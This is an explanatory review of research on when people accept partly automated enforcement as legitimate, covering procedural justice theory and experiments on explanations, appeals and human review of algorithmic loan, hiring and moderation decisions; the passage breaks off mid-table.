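# Explanation, appeal and outcome control in partly automated enforcement: what keeps it legitimate in people's eyes

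## What partly automated enforcement is and how its perceived legitimacy is studied

Partly automated enforcement is rule enforcement in which software carries out at least one step and people carry out, or could carry out, others. Examples include speed cameras, filters that take down social media posts, and programs that compare benefit payments with tax records. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied when the people subject to such enforcement accept it as rightful. Most of the theory they use is older than the software and comes from research on courts, policing and workplaces that began in the 1970s.

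Enforcement has five steps: making a rule, detecting a possible breach, deciding whether there was one, applying a penalty, and reviewing the decision if someone objects. Suppose a city closes a bus lane to private cars between seven and ten in the morning. A camera photographs every vehicle in the lane, and software reads the number plates and discards the photographs of buses. A council officer may look at the remaining photographs and decide each case, or the software may decide alone. A program then prints and posts the fines. A driver who objects writes to the council, where a clerk or another program reviews the case. Automation also changes the rule a little, because a programmer has to decide on exceptions in advance that an officer on the street could decide on the spot, such as whether a driver may pull into the lane to let an ambulance through.

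Human oversight means that a person supervises or checks the first decision, as when an officer checks photographs before the fines go out. Hearing an appeal is a separate job, even if the same officer does both. The officer checks the photographs before the driver knows about the case, so the officer will learn about the ambulance only if it is in the picture.

### Legitimacy and the things measured in its place

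Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the people subject to an authority, that the authority or its decision is rightful and that they ought to accept it. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, separate this descriptive sense from a normative one, in which legitimacy depends on whether the authority is actually justified. Lawrence Solum's *Procedural justice* (2004) uses the normative sense. It argues that courts must aim at accuracy and give the parties reasonable rights to take part, a claim that opinion surveys could not refute. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, surveyed people about decisions that companies make by algorithm, and they state that their results are not a defence of the practice. The two kinds of legitimacy can differ, since drivers might resent a carefully run bus-lane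 scheme and accept one whose camera misreads one plate in ten.

Researchers measure the belief in different ways. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology whose work dominates the field, looks for two attitudes, a sense of obligation to obey the authorities and a sense of trust and confidence in them (Tyler and Mentovich, 2023, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*). The political scientist James Gibson focuses more on the institution than on the encounter, asking whether people want the institution to exist and whether they accept its power over a given kind of case. Gibson puts most weight on "diffuse support", the goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they dislike, rather than "specific support" for one decision or policy. A driver who thinks the council got a fine wrong but wants the cameras to stay gives the scheme only diffuse support.

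Many studies measure neither, and instead ask about fairness or trust or record what people do. Martin and Waldman treat legitimacy as distinct from fairness and trust. In the bus lane example, someone may find the council's procedure perfectly fair and still deny that the private firm running the cameras has the right to fine people. Compliance is an even less direct measure of legitimacy, since people also pay because the fine will double if they wait.

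*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, reports a survey in which Tyler and Yuen Huo asked Californians about their dealings with legal authorities. Trust in the authority's motives and fair treatment were linked more strongly to acceptance of the result than to compliance. For acceptance, the standardised coefficients were .46 for trust, .32 for fair treatment and .09 for the fairness of the result (0 would mean no link). For compliance, they were .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo explained that fear of punishment can produce compliance but not acceptance. A meta-analysis of 95 samples, whose abstract appears in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), did find that perceived procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance all correlate, though the strength of the links varied widely between samples. A study of fairness ratings is therefore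 some evidence about legitimacy, but weaker evidence about whether people will comply.

### What an enforcer can offer

An explanation is information about the rule, the evidence or the reasons behind a decision. For the bus-lane fine, it might be the photograph, the time and the text of the restriction. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, divide explanation into clarity about the standards a decision-maker uses and an account of how a particular result came about. This distinction matters because a driver can fully understand the rule without knowing what the camera recorded.

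Voice is the chance to put one's side to the decision-maker. Many authors equate it with process control, although some use "process control" more broadly, to include power over what evidence the decision-maker considers. An appeal is a right to have someone or something else examine a decision and decide the case again. Most appeals include voice, but an appeal would lack it if a council re-ran the disputed case through better software without hearing from the driver.

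Outcome control is the power of the people affected to change, choose or veto the result. Enforcement leaves little room for it, since a fine that offenders could cancel would hardly work as a penalty. People do have some outcome control in a few cases, such as when a driver can choose between paying a fine and attending a driving course, or when members of an online group vote on whether to lift a ban.

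Lee and colleagues use the term differently. They define outcome control as the ability to appeal or modify a decision after it is made, and also call it the right to appeal. But their experiment let people rearrange a division of goods among themselves, whereas in an appeal someone else still decides. The experiment therefore did not test appeals, though readers could easily take its finding that "outcome control" raised perceived fairness as evidence for them.

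### Control, rules and respect

The idea that control matters goes back to John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, who sorted ways of settling disputes by two kinds of control. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their definitions from a 1978 article. Decision control is the degree to which the disputants can dictate the outcome, and process control is control over developing and selecting the information on which the outcome will rest. In bargaining, the parties have both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep control of the decision. In an adversarial trial, they give up the decision to a judge but keep much of the process control, because each side finds and presents its own evidence. They have neither when an inquisitor investigates and rules alone. A fine that arrives by post with no means of reply resembles this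 last procedure, and a hearing makes the process somewhat more like a trial for the driver.

Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students, leaving out words like "judge" and "lawyer", and a strong majority picked the adversarial one as fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in some European countries with inquisitorial courts, but Sevier cites a comparison in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial procedure.

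Sevier also points out that Thibaut and Walker's theory was about how to settle disputes, not about legitimacy. They distinguished disputes about truth, for which they recommended an inquisitor, from conflicts of interest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and they treated all legal cases as conflicts of interest. Sevier's three experiments suggest that the public does not. People saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly a matter of truth, and they were readier to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the kind of dispute. Much automated enforcement depends on a simple question of fact, such as whether the car was in the lane at 8:40. Drivers may therefore care more about whether the camera was right than about having their say, but this extrapolates from Sevier's participants, who were judging legal tribunals.

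Control is one item on a longer list by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. His *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980) was about how people allocate rewards and resources, but its six rules now serve as a general checklist for fair procedure. The rules, as named in Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?*, are consistency (treating like cases alike), bias suppression (keeping the decision-maker's own interests out), accuracy (relying on good information), correctability (allowing mistakes to be corrected), representation (taking account of everyone concerned) and ethicality (respecting ordinary moral standards). Software may do well on consistency, since it applies the same test to every number plate, but correctability has to come from elsewhere, usually an appeal.

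Evidence on how much each rule matters to people under enforcement is patchy. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, surveyed 341 Australian chief executives of small organisations about the regulators who oversaw them. Consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality formed one general judgment of procedural justice, but accuracy was not part of it. Only control was associated with changes in the organisations' compliance.

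Tyler argues that people who experience fair procedures come to see the authority as legitimate and therefore accept its decisions. Gibson disputed the direction of the first effect, arguing that people who already see an institution as legitimate tend to call its procedures fair. In a 1987 national survey, Gibson found a correlation of .42 between fairness and legitimacy, .15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and a negligible .05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that this pattern is what we should expect if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, because the effect would then be about .42 × .15, or .06. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the data are consistent with Tyler's account. MacCoun concludes that later evidence favors Tyler on balance, but that causation almost surely runs both ways. Some apparent approval of a new automated scheme's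 procedures may therefore be goodwill that the council had already earned.

Researchers also disagree about why people care about procedure. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, in which people want to present their evidence because it improves their chance of a good result. Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind gave a relational explanation, in which people judge their standing in the group by how an authority treats them. On this view, a neutral, trustworthy and polite official confirms that they matter, whatever the official decides.

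Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the relational and instrumental accounts in a 1990 experiment. Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some had no say in the goal, some gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed it, and others gave their opinion only after hearing the decision, when it could no longer make any difference. The students who spoke afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than those with no say did, and those who spoke before the decision rated it fairer still. If people valued voice only for its influence on the outcome, speaking afterwards should not have made the procedure seem fairer. The relational account explains why it did, and the instrumental account is the obvious explanation for the additional effect of speaking before the decision.

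Other work is also consistent with both instrumental and non-instrumental motives. In *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) predicted that people would rate a procedure with more process control as fairer whether or not the result was binding, and later studies have generally supported this. In *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, instrumental concerns, non-instrumental concerns and the conduct of the third party all helped explain fairness judgments in nearly every situation. The exception was that instrumental concerns did not help explain the judgments of people who had won.

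However, the 1990 experiment differs considerably from enforcement. Nobody accused the students of anything, only a work target was at stake, and a person listened to them. On the instrumental account, an accurate program should satisfy an appellant as well as an accurate clerk would. The relational account implies that it matters who or what is listening, but the older studies had no reason to test whether a program can convey respect the way a clerk can.

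An authority can also use late voice to make people content with a bad decision. MacCoun describes a settlement conference in an injury case where the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, after which she agreed to the settlement. She may have got what she needed, but some scholars see the potential for misuse as a reason to distrust designing procedures for satisfaction.

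People's answers also depend on when researchers ask. In a study by Tyler, Huo and Lind that MacCoun describes, participants who did not yet know the result preferred whichever procedure promised them the best outcome. Once they knew the result, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. Surveys that ask people to imagine a fine, or to choose among schemes that have not yet affected them, may therefore make the instrumental motive look stronger than it is among people who have just received a fine.

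### How features combine

An enforcer can offer several features at once, and their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how far drivers might accept a fine in a city that offers an explanation, an appeal, both or neither.

| Pattern | Neither | Explanation only | Appeal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features add up | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
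| They reinforce each other | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| They substitute for each other | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In every row, an explanation alone raises the rating by half a point, and an appeal alone raises it by a full point. When the two effects simply add up, offering both raises it by 1.5 points. With reinforcement, offering both raises it by 2.5 points, perhaps because a driver who has seen the photograph knows what to contest. With substitution, the increase is only 1 point, as the appeal may already have given drivers whatever reassurance the explanation would have supplied. Statisticians call the departure from simple addition an interaction. It equals the sum of the ratings for "both" and "neither" minus the sum of the ratings for each feature alone, which is 0 when the effects add up, 1.0 with reinforcement and −0.5 with substitution.

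To estimate how two features interact, a study must vary them independently, so that all four combinations occur. A researcher who gives everyone an explanation and later adds an appeal learns what the appeal adds to the explanation, but not what the appeal does alone. Interactions are also hard to estimate precisely. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either feature's average effect, so a researcher needs about four times as many participants to measure it equally well. Finding "no significant interaction" in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the effects of the two features add up.

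The best-documented interaction in this literature is between procedure and outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples, most of them American, and found that fair procedure made more difference when the outcome was bad than when it was good. They describe an experiment by Jerald Greenberg that measured behaviour and found that participants who had done clerical work stole the most when both their pay and the way it was set were unfair. Psychologists have proposed that information about procedures and outcomes can substitute for each other, since people can use either to judge whether to trust an authority.

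This matters for enforcement because of outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision went for or against the person judging it. Nearly everyone who receives a fine has had an unfavourable outcome, whereas a study of loans or hiring can include people who got what they wanted. Procedure might therefore matter more to fined drivers than to an average loan applicant. But the pattern is less certain than the number of samples suggests. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool the effects in a meta-analysis, and they tabulated only studies with a significant interaction on at least one main measure, so it is unclear how many other studies tested for the interaction without finding it.

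### Whether the decisions are right

All these ratings measure what people think of the enforcement, whereas outcome quality is how often the final decisions are right. A decision can be wrong because it penalises someone who did nothing wrong or because it leaves a breach unpunished. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the bus lane in a month and 500 of them break the rule. If the software fines 450 of those 500, along with 30 drivers who were entitled to be there, it has missed 50 breaches and issued 30 wrongful fines, for a total of 80 mistakes.

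Now 60 drivers appeal, 20 of them innocent, and the council cancels 18 fines, all of them wrongful. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in a reversal, is 30 per cent. Of the 480 fines issued, 30 were wrongful, or about 6 per cent. Nobody could work out that share from the appeals, because the drivers who appeal are not a random sample of those the software fined. Twelve wrongful fines still stand, ten of them against people who never appealed. The 50 missed breaches also stand, because they led to no fines that anyone could appeal. If the clerk had also cancelled some deserved fines, the overturn rate would have risen and the decisions would have got worse.

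People can find a procedure fair even if it is not good at establishing facts. In an experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker that Sevier describes, participants acting as advocates told the court almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while those acting as neutral investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. Other experiments favour the use of advocates, because the results of similar earlier cases swayed decision-makers in an inquisitorial procedure but not those who heard both sides argue.

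## A rejected loan: an experiment that varied explanation, appeal and human oversight together

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied explanation, appeal and human oversight independently, along with the stakes of the decision, in an experiment with 267 online participants. Participants read about a bank loan decision, which, unlike enforcement, involves no accusation of wrongdoing. But the loan was always refused, so the outcome was unfavourable, as a fine is.

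In a preliminary study, 58 people compared five kinds of explanation for a refused home loan. The most popular kind gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have reversed the decision. When asked what they would contest, 28 people named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of artificial intelligence (AI). The main experiment therefore used the most popular explanation and two forms of appeal, one for each complaint.

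### What the participants read

Participants read about Kim, who applied for a loan on a bank's website and supplied ten pieces of information, including income, credit score, education and number of dependants. A few hours later the bank rejected the application by email. The rest of the story varied by condition.

| Feature | Version | What the participant read |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None | The AI system uses some of Kim's information |
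| Explanation | Given | The weight of each item, and three changes that would each have secured the loan: borrowing 5 per cent less, earning 10 per cent more, or having a "Very Good" credit score |
| Human oversight | None | The AI system decides every application |
| Human oversight | Present | A bank employee makes the final decision whenever the system has low confidence |
| Appeal | None | Kim cannot request a review, because the bank wants to handle applications quickly |
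| Appeal | New information | Kim can object and add information, and the same system decides again |
| Appeal | New decision-maker | A human makes a completely new decision from the information Kim already gave |
| Stakes | Low or high | The loan is for a holiday or for a house |

These versions combine into 24 conditions (2 × 2 × 3 × 2), and each participant saw one. The two appeals differ both in who reviews the case and in whether Kim has a voice. In the appeal with new information, Kim can add to the case, but the system that just refused the loan reviews it again. The appeal to a new decision-maker sends the case to a person without letting Kim add anything. No participant learned how an appeal ended.

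### What changed the ratings

Participants then rated the process on scales coded from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Four questions measured informational fairness, meaning whether Kim had received thorough, reasonable, tailored and understandable information. Seven measured procedural fairness. They covered voice, influence over the outcome, consistency, lack of bias, use of suitable factors, correctability and ethicality, and largely follow Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control and Leventhal's rules.

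The explanation raised informational fairness (partial eta squared 0.22). After removing the differences in ratings that the other features account for, 22 per cent of the remaining variation was associated with whether participants saw the explanation. The rest was disagreement among participants who read the same thing. An appeal raised procedural fairness (partial eta squared 0.14), and the two forms of appeal did not differ detectably. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The stakes did not change the effect of any other feature, although participants considered the house loan more important.

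Both positive results follow partly from what the questions asked. People who had read the explanation would naturally find the information more thorough than people who had read almost nothing. The procedural scale includes a question about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the appeal affected that answer far more than any other (partial eta squared 0.46). The appeal also affected answers about voice, so the result shows more than that participants had noticed it, but the overall figure of 0.14 makes the change look more general than it was.

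Yurrita and colleagues also asked participants to rate overall fairness. A one-point difference in procedural fairness was associated with a 0.87-point difference in the overall rating, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. If those links are causal, a bank that can add only one feature should probably choose the appeal, since the explanation mainly improved informational fairness. But the links are correlations, and people who like a process in general tend to rate it well on every question.

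The researchers had expected an explanation to change the effect of an appeal, since people need to know the grounds of a decision to contest it. They found no sign of this. The Bayes factor was about 13 in favour of no interaction, meaning the ratings were about 13 times as probable under simple addition of the two effects as under an interaction. A reader who began with even odds should now favour simple addition by 13 to 1, though one who had good reasons to expect an interaction should be less confident. The factor also depends on how large an interaction the rival hypothesis predicts.

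### An appeal with little voice

Even with an appeal, participants on average denied that Kim had a voice in the process or influence over the result.

| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | New information | New decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The low ratings for influence are reasonable, since neither appeal gave Kim any outcome control. The ratings for voice are harder to explain, because participants rated the appeal that let Kim speak no higher than the one that did not. They may have assumed that a human reviewer would listen, whatever the description said. They may also have answered from a general impression of the process, in which case the questions did not fully distinguish voice from influence.

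Their written comments slightly support the first reading. Forty-seven of the 267 asked for a chance to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person, and some thought a person would have been lenient with an applicant who had missed the threshold by so little. On the one question about ethics, participants also rated the human reviewer higher than the repeat decision by the same system, whether or not an employee had overseen the first decision. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it was one of many.

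An earlier experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) seems to conflict with these results. As Yurrita and colleagues describe it, participants compared several ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision and rated an appeal with new information as the fairest, explaining that it gave people a voice. When they had to trade features off, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. The two findings on voice may be compatible, because someone can prefer the appeal that offers the most voice and still think it offers very little. Lyons and colleagues relied on the reasons people gave for their preference, while Yurrita and colleagues asked whether people agreed that Kim had a voice.

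People do seem to care who reviews a case when nothing else is at stake. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them more easily and so get a better result. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. This fits the instrumental account of voice. It also shows why a popular appeal may not be an accurate one, since a reviewer ought to be influenced by a driver's evidence of an ambulance but not by mere persuasiveness.

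### What 267 people can establish

The loan experiment had 24 conditions, with about 11 people in each. The main results rest on larger groups, because the comparison between explanation and no explanation uses everyone, about 133 people on each side, and each version of the appeal had about 89. Estimates of how explanation and appeal combine are less precise. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error on their interaction at half a standard deviation in either direction (the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average). The appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. A very large interaction is therefore unlikely, but an appeal could still raise those ratings 50% more for people who have an explanation than for people who don't.

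The wording of the conditions also affects what the comparisons mean. Participants without an appeal read that the bank had ruled one out to save time. This may have annoyed them, so part of the measured benefit of an appeal could reflect the harm done by refusing one so bluntly. Participants without an explanation still saw the list of information the bank had requested, so the experiment may understate the difference between a full explanation and none.

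A larger doubt is that the people rating the system had lost nothing themselves. Yurrita and colleagues used the story about Kim to keep self-interest out of the ratings, and they acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently to a refusal of their own. Participants also encountered the system only once, and the appeal was a sentence on a screen, with no form, wait or second refusal. All spoke English as a first language and lived in richer countries. The experiment shows how onlookers judge the description of an appeal. This is a fair guide to how the public might receive a new scheme, but a poor guide to how people feel after using it.

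Loan refusals and fines also need different explanations. A refused applicant can use the information that borrowing 5 per cent less would have worked, but a fined driver learns nothing from being told that staying out of the bus lane would have avoided the fine, and needs the evidence instead. Appeals against loan decisions tend to dispute how the bank weighs true facts, whereas many appeals against fines dispute the facts themselves, which new information can settle. The benefit of an appeal may well carry over to enforcement, but this experiment doesn't show that it would be the same size.

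### How much the human does

The researchers had predicted that human oversight would have an effect, but they found none, with a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of no effect. Participants even rated the process with oversight as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased. In their comments, 75 people asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already had some. Another 39 thought that automation removed human bias. One participant wrote that the process was fair because AI cannot be biased, a mistaken belief that would make any automated scheme look more legitimate than it deserves.

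One possible reason is that the bank employee did so little. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied the amount of human work directly. Their 1,598 American participants judged how officials would order police searches, admit pupils to schools and assign refugees to towns. In the policing case, the authorities would predict violent assaults and then search everyone in a small area of the city. The average fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

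| Who assesses the case and decides | Fairness |
|---|---|
| A human, who always does a separate analysis as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| A human, who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm, with no human able to override it | 4.64 |

The bank's arrangement most resembles the third row, where a person only sometimes looks at the case. That procedure scored 0.20 points higher than full automation, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The loan experiment could easily have missed a difference this small, because its margin of error for the effect of oversight was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Its result is harder to reconcile with the larger gain from having a human analyse every case. The evidence for that gain is mixed, however, since an earlier experiment on algorithmic decisions by Ruotong Wang and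 colleagues detected no gain in fairness from having a human supervise every decision.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they expected each procedure to be. Participants expected the most accuracy when a human and an algorithm both analyse every case, which explained much of that procedure's lead over a human working alone. But their dislike of full automation remained about as strong after the researchers controlled for expected accuracy. Lower error rates alone may therefore not make people accept a system that no official can overrule. The policing case is closer to enforcement than a loan is, but it concerns where the police search, and no participant judged a penalty against a named person.

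In a follow-up, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied an enforcement case, the detection of illegal holiday rentals, which they took from a system proposed by the city of Amsterdam. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, then surveyed 223 participants about a municipality that used either software alone or software and a human together. The survey also varied whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

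Participants saw the combination of human and software as more able and more benevolent than software alone, and an additional analysis suggested that they also saw it as having more integrity. The kind of software and the source of the data had no detectable overall effect. People who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker rated the process as fairer, and these two perceptions appeared to explain why human involvement helped. Benevolence did not have the same role. This fits a little awkwardly with the relational account, under which people should care a good deal about whether an authority means well, although integrity is also partly a judgment about motives. The evidence that these perceptions affect fairness ratings is weaker than the evidence that human involvement changes the perceptions, because the researchers randomly assigned human involvement but only measured the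 perceptions.

Participants who agreed with the policy on holiday rentals also tended to rate the process as fairer, apparently because they credited the decision-maker with more integrity. An enforcer could therefore mistake opposition to a rule for a fault in its procedure, and add human checks that don't address the complaint.

The effect of involving a human varies with the setting and with the job the human does, and a 2026 experiment on hiring found a large effect. Whether the human improves the decisions is a separate question. *Second Opinions* (2026) used records from LendingClub, an American lending company that randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles on paper, those checked by a person paid higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. Human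 review thus added accuracy at the borrowers' expense, and most people who asked for a human in the loan experiment do not seem to have wanted that.

### What kind of explanation

The loan experiment tested only one, fairly full explanation. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation: the weight of each factor, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. Its fictional decisions included loans, promotions, car insurance, and a bank freezing accounts on suspicion of money laundering. The last is automated enforcement by a private firm.

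In one online study, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either with one style of explanation throughout or with no explanation. The style made little difference to how fair they found the process. In another study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refusal. This time the styles differed clearly in how fair they seemed, and the explanation citing a similar past case did worst. Interviews with 19 people suggest why. Several objected that another customer's failure to repay proved nothing about this one. One participant, told what percentage of women had had their accounts frozen, said nobody could do anything with that figure.

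The same difference in design may explain why Lyons and colleagues found one form of appeal fairer than the others and Yurrita and colleagues did not. Participants in the earlier experiment compared the appeals, while those in the loan experiment saw at most one. Someone who is fined usually sees only the procedure that applies to their fine, so the smaller differences between separate groups are probably a better guide to how people react in practice. Comparisons are more useful for predicting which design residents would choose if a city consulted them on several.

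Explanations that differ in substance can still produce large differences between separate groups. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave 4,250 people in Germany official notices about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. The notices came from a human or an automated system, and gave one of four kinds of reasons or none. The table shows how much each kind raised perceived fairness, rated from 1 to 7, compared with a notice without reasons.

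| Reasons in the notice | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and what caused the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case worked best, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. Without reasons, people rated a human decision about 0.6 points fairer than an automated one. Stating the cause, for instance that the chosen daycare centres had no places left, raised the rating of an automated decision by 1.2 points and shrank the gap to less than 0.2. A human decision and a stated cause therefore partly substitute for each other. Together they added 1.4 points, less than the 1.8 their separate effects add up to. The loan experiment's planned tests did not include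 this pairing of explanation with human involvement, and the much larger German sample allowed a far more precise estimate of it.

If the pattern extends to fines, a city that automates its bus-lane cameras could recover most of the lost goodwill by sending each driver the photograph and the time, and would gain much less by quoting the traffic order. This is a guess, because the notices concerned places and permissions, and the participants were again judging other people's cases. The first row of the table is another reason for caution, because a sentence saying only that the authority had followed the regulations made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, even though it told the applicant nothing about the case. In the university case, when a human had decided, that sentence raised perceived fairness as much as the individual reasons did.

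## Appeals against errors, bad outcomes and improper grounds: two survey experiments

Participants in the loan experiment knew that the bank had refused Kim, but not how often its system made mistakes. An appeal might matter more to people who know that a system often errs, and less if the decision rests on an improper ground, such as race. Two research teams have varied these things independently of the procedure. Most of their scenarios concern customers and job applicants, so only part of this evidence is about enforcement.

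### Company decisions on good and bad grounds

Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 20 to 30 short scenarios and used a slider, coded from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The slider measured perceived legitimacy directly, which the loan experiment did not, but each participant had to decide what "legitimate" meant.

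In eight of the surveys a computer program made the decision. It chose which adverts or songs a person would get, whom a company would hire, which insurance claims to pay, or which videos a platform would take down. The takedowns are enforcement, but of an odd kind, because the program relied on the poster's past and predicted behaviour. Depending on the survey, the scenario could also include:

- an outcome, either good or bad for the person concerned
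- the grounds, which "it turns out" partly included the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race and ethnicity
- a form of governance, which was notice that a program had decided, an impact assessment, a yearly outside audit, a professional hired to oversee the program, or an appeal to a review board.

The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating. The figures for race are relative to decisions that used online activity, and the figures for an appeal are relative to notice alone.

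| What varied besides the kind of decision | Bad outcome | Use of race | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −43.9 | – | – |
| Grounds | – | −46.6 | – |
| Governance | – | – | +4.5 |
| Outcome and grounds | −15.2 | −42.4 | – |
| Outcome and governance | −27.4 | – | +8.3 |
| Grounds and governance | – | −43.7 | +1.1 |
| All three | −16.7 | −39.6 | +1.7 |

The penalty of 44 points for a bad outcome comes from the survey in which participants had little else to judge. It fell to 27 points when the scenarios also described governance, and to about 16 when they also gave the grounds. The penalty for using race stayed between 40 and 47 points throughout. Good outcomes had an average rating of 33 when the scenario did not mention grounds and −34 when the program had used race. Participants therefore thought a good outcome reached partly through race was much less legitimate than a bad outcome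 with no stated grounds, which averaged −4.

The remaining survey with all these details described decisions by people instead of a program. Using race again lowered ratings by about 40 points, and the average rating was −17, compared with −21 in the matching survey about a program. Once participants knew the outcome and the grounds for a decision, their ratings depended little on whether a person or a program had made it.

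An appeal was the only form of governance that clearly improved on notice, but the gain was small. In the two surveys that involved improper grounds, the gain was under 2 points and could easily be due to chance. The audit helped slightly in one survey and hurt slightly in another. The professional overseer never did better than notice, and in one survey it did 6 points worse.

Martin and Waldman also report that appeals help much more after a bad outcome than after a good one. Ratings of decisions with bad outcomes averaged −4 without any governance and 18 with an appeal, while ratings of those with good outcomes rose only from 33 to 36. This fits the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld described, in which procedure matters most to people who have lost. However, the ratings with and without an appeal come from different surveys, and participants in the survey without appeals read nothing about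 governance. Some of the 22-point gain may come from learning that the company had told people anything. In the survey that varied both outcome and governance, decisions with an appeal were rated 8 points higher on average than decisions with notice. If the appeal added nothing after good outcomes, it added about 17 points after bad ones.

The same kind of comparison between surveys suggests that an appeal raised the rating of decisions that used the day of the week by 9 points, but raised the rating of decisions that used race by only 2. One plausible reason is that reversing a single decision on appeal does not change a program that wrongly uses race in how it treats everyone. If this carries over to enforcement, a city that placed its cameras according to residents' ethnicity probably could not fix the harm by hearing appeals.

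Participants also rated decisions about hiring and insurance lower than decisions about adverts and music, by 47 points in the survey that varied only the type of decision. Martin and Waldman attribute this to the importance of the decisions. But the insurance program chose which claims to pay by predicting which customers would fight a refusal, and participants may have objected to that instead.

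### Known error rates and a human overseer

A bad outcome is not necessarily a mistake, since a company can be right to turn an applicant down. Waldman and Martin studied mistakes in a companion paper about government, *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). Its scenarios covered decisions about potholes, school funds, police patrols, health services and parole. Each scenario stated the share of decisions that a review had found to be wrong, which ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. Using the same slider as before, 294 people rated decisions by a program and another 305 rated decisions by a group of officials.

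Participants were more forgiving of errors by the program than by the officials. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating by 11 points for the program and 15 for the officials. Even so, the program's decisions had a clearly positive average rating (18 points) only when 10 per cent of them were wrong. The average was about zero at 20 per cent and −26 at 50 per cent.

Hiring a professional to oversee the program raised its rating by 11 points compared with notice, about as much as removing 10 percentage points of error. The gain was 19 points for parole and 17 for police patrols, but only 2 for potholes, a difference that could be due to chance. Programs with neither notice nor oversight scored 23 points lower than those with notice. However, as with the refusal of an appeal in the loan experiment, participants read an explicit statement that the organisation would not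 tell citizens, which may have annoyed them more than a scenario that didn't mention notice.

An overseer helped here but not in the surveys about companies, probably because these participants had just read that many decisions were wrong, which gave the overseer an obvious job. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in who was deciding and about what. Waldman and Martin did not report whether oversight helped more when errors were more common, which would have helped to show whether people valued it for catching mistakes.

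### Choosing between hiring systems

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this for several features at once. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. Participants were therefore judging a system that might reject them rather than one that had rejected somebody else, although the choice was hypothetical.

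A six-row table described each system, and the researchers chose the value in each row at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them estimate each feature's effect separately. The error rate, the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, was 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
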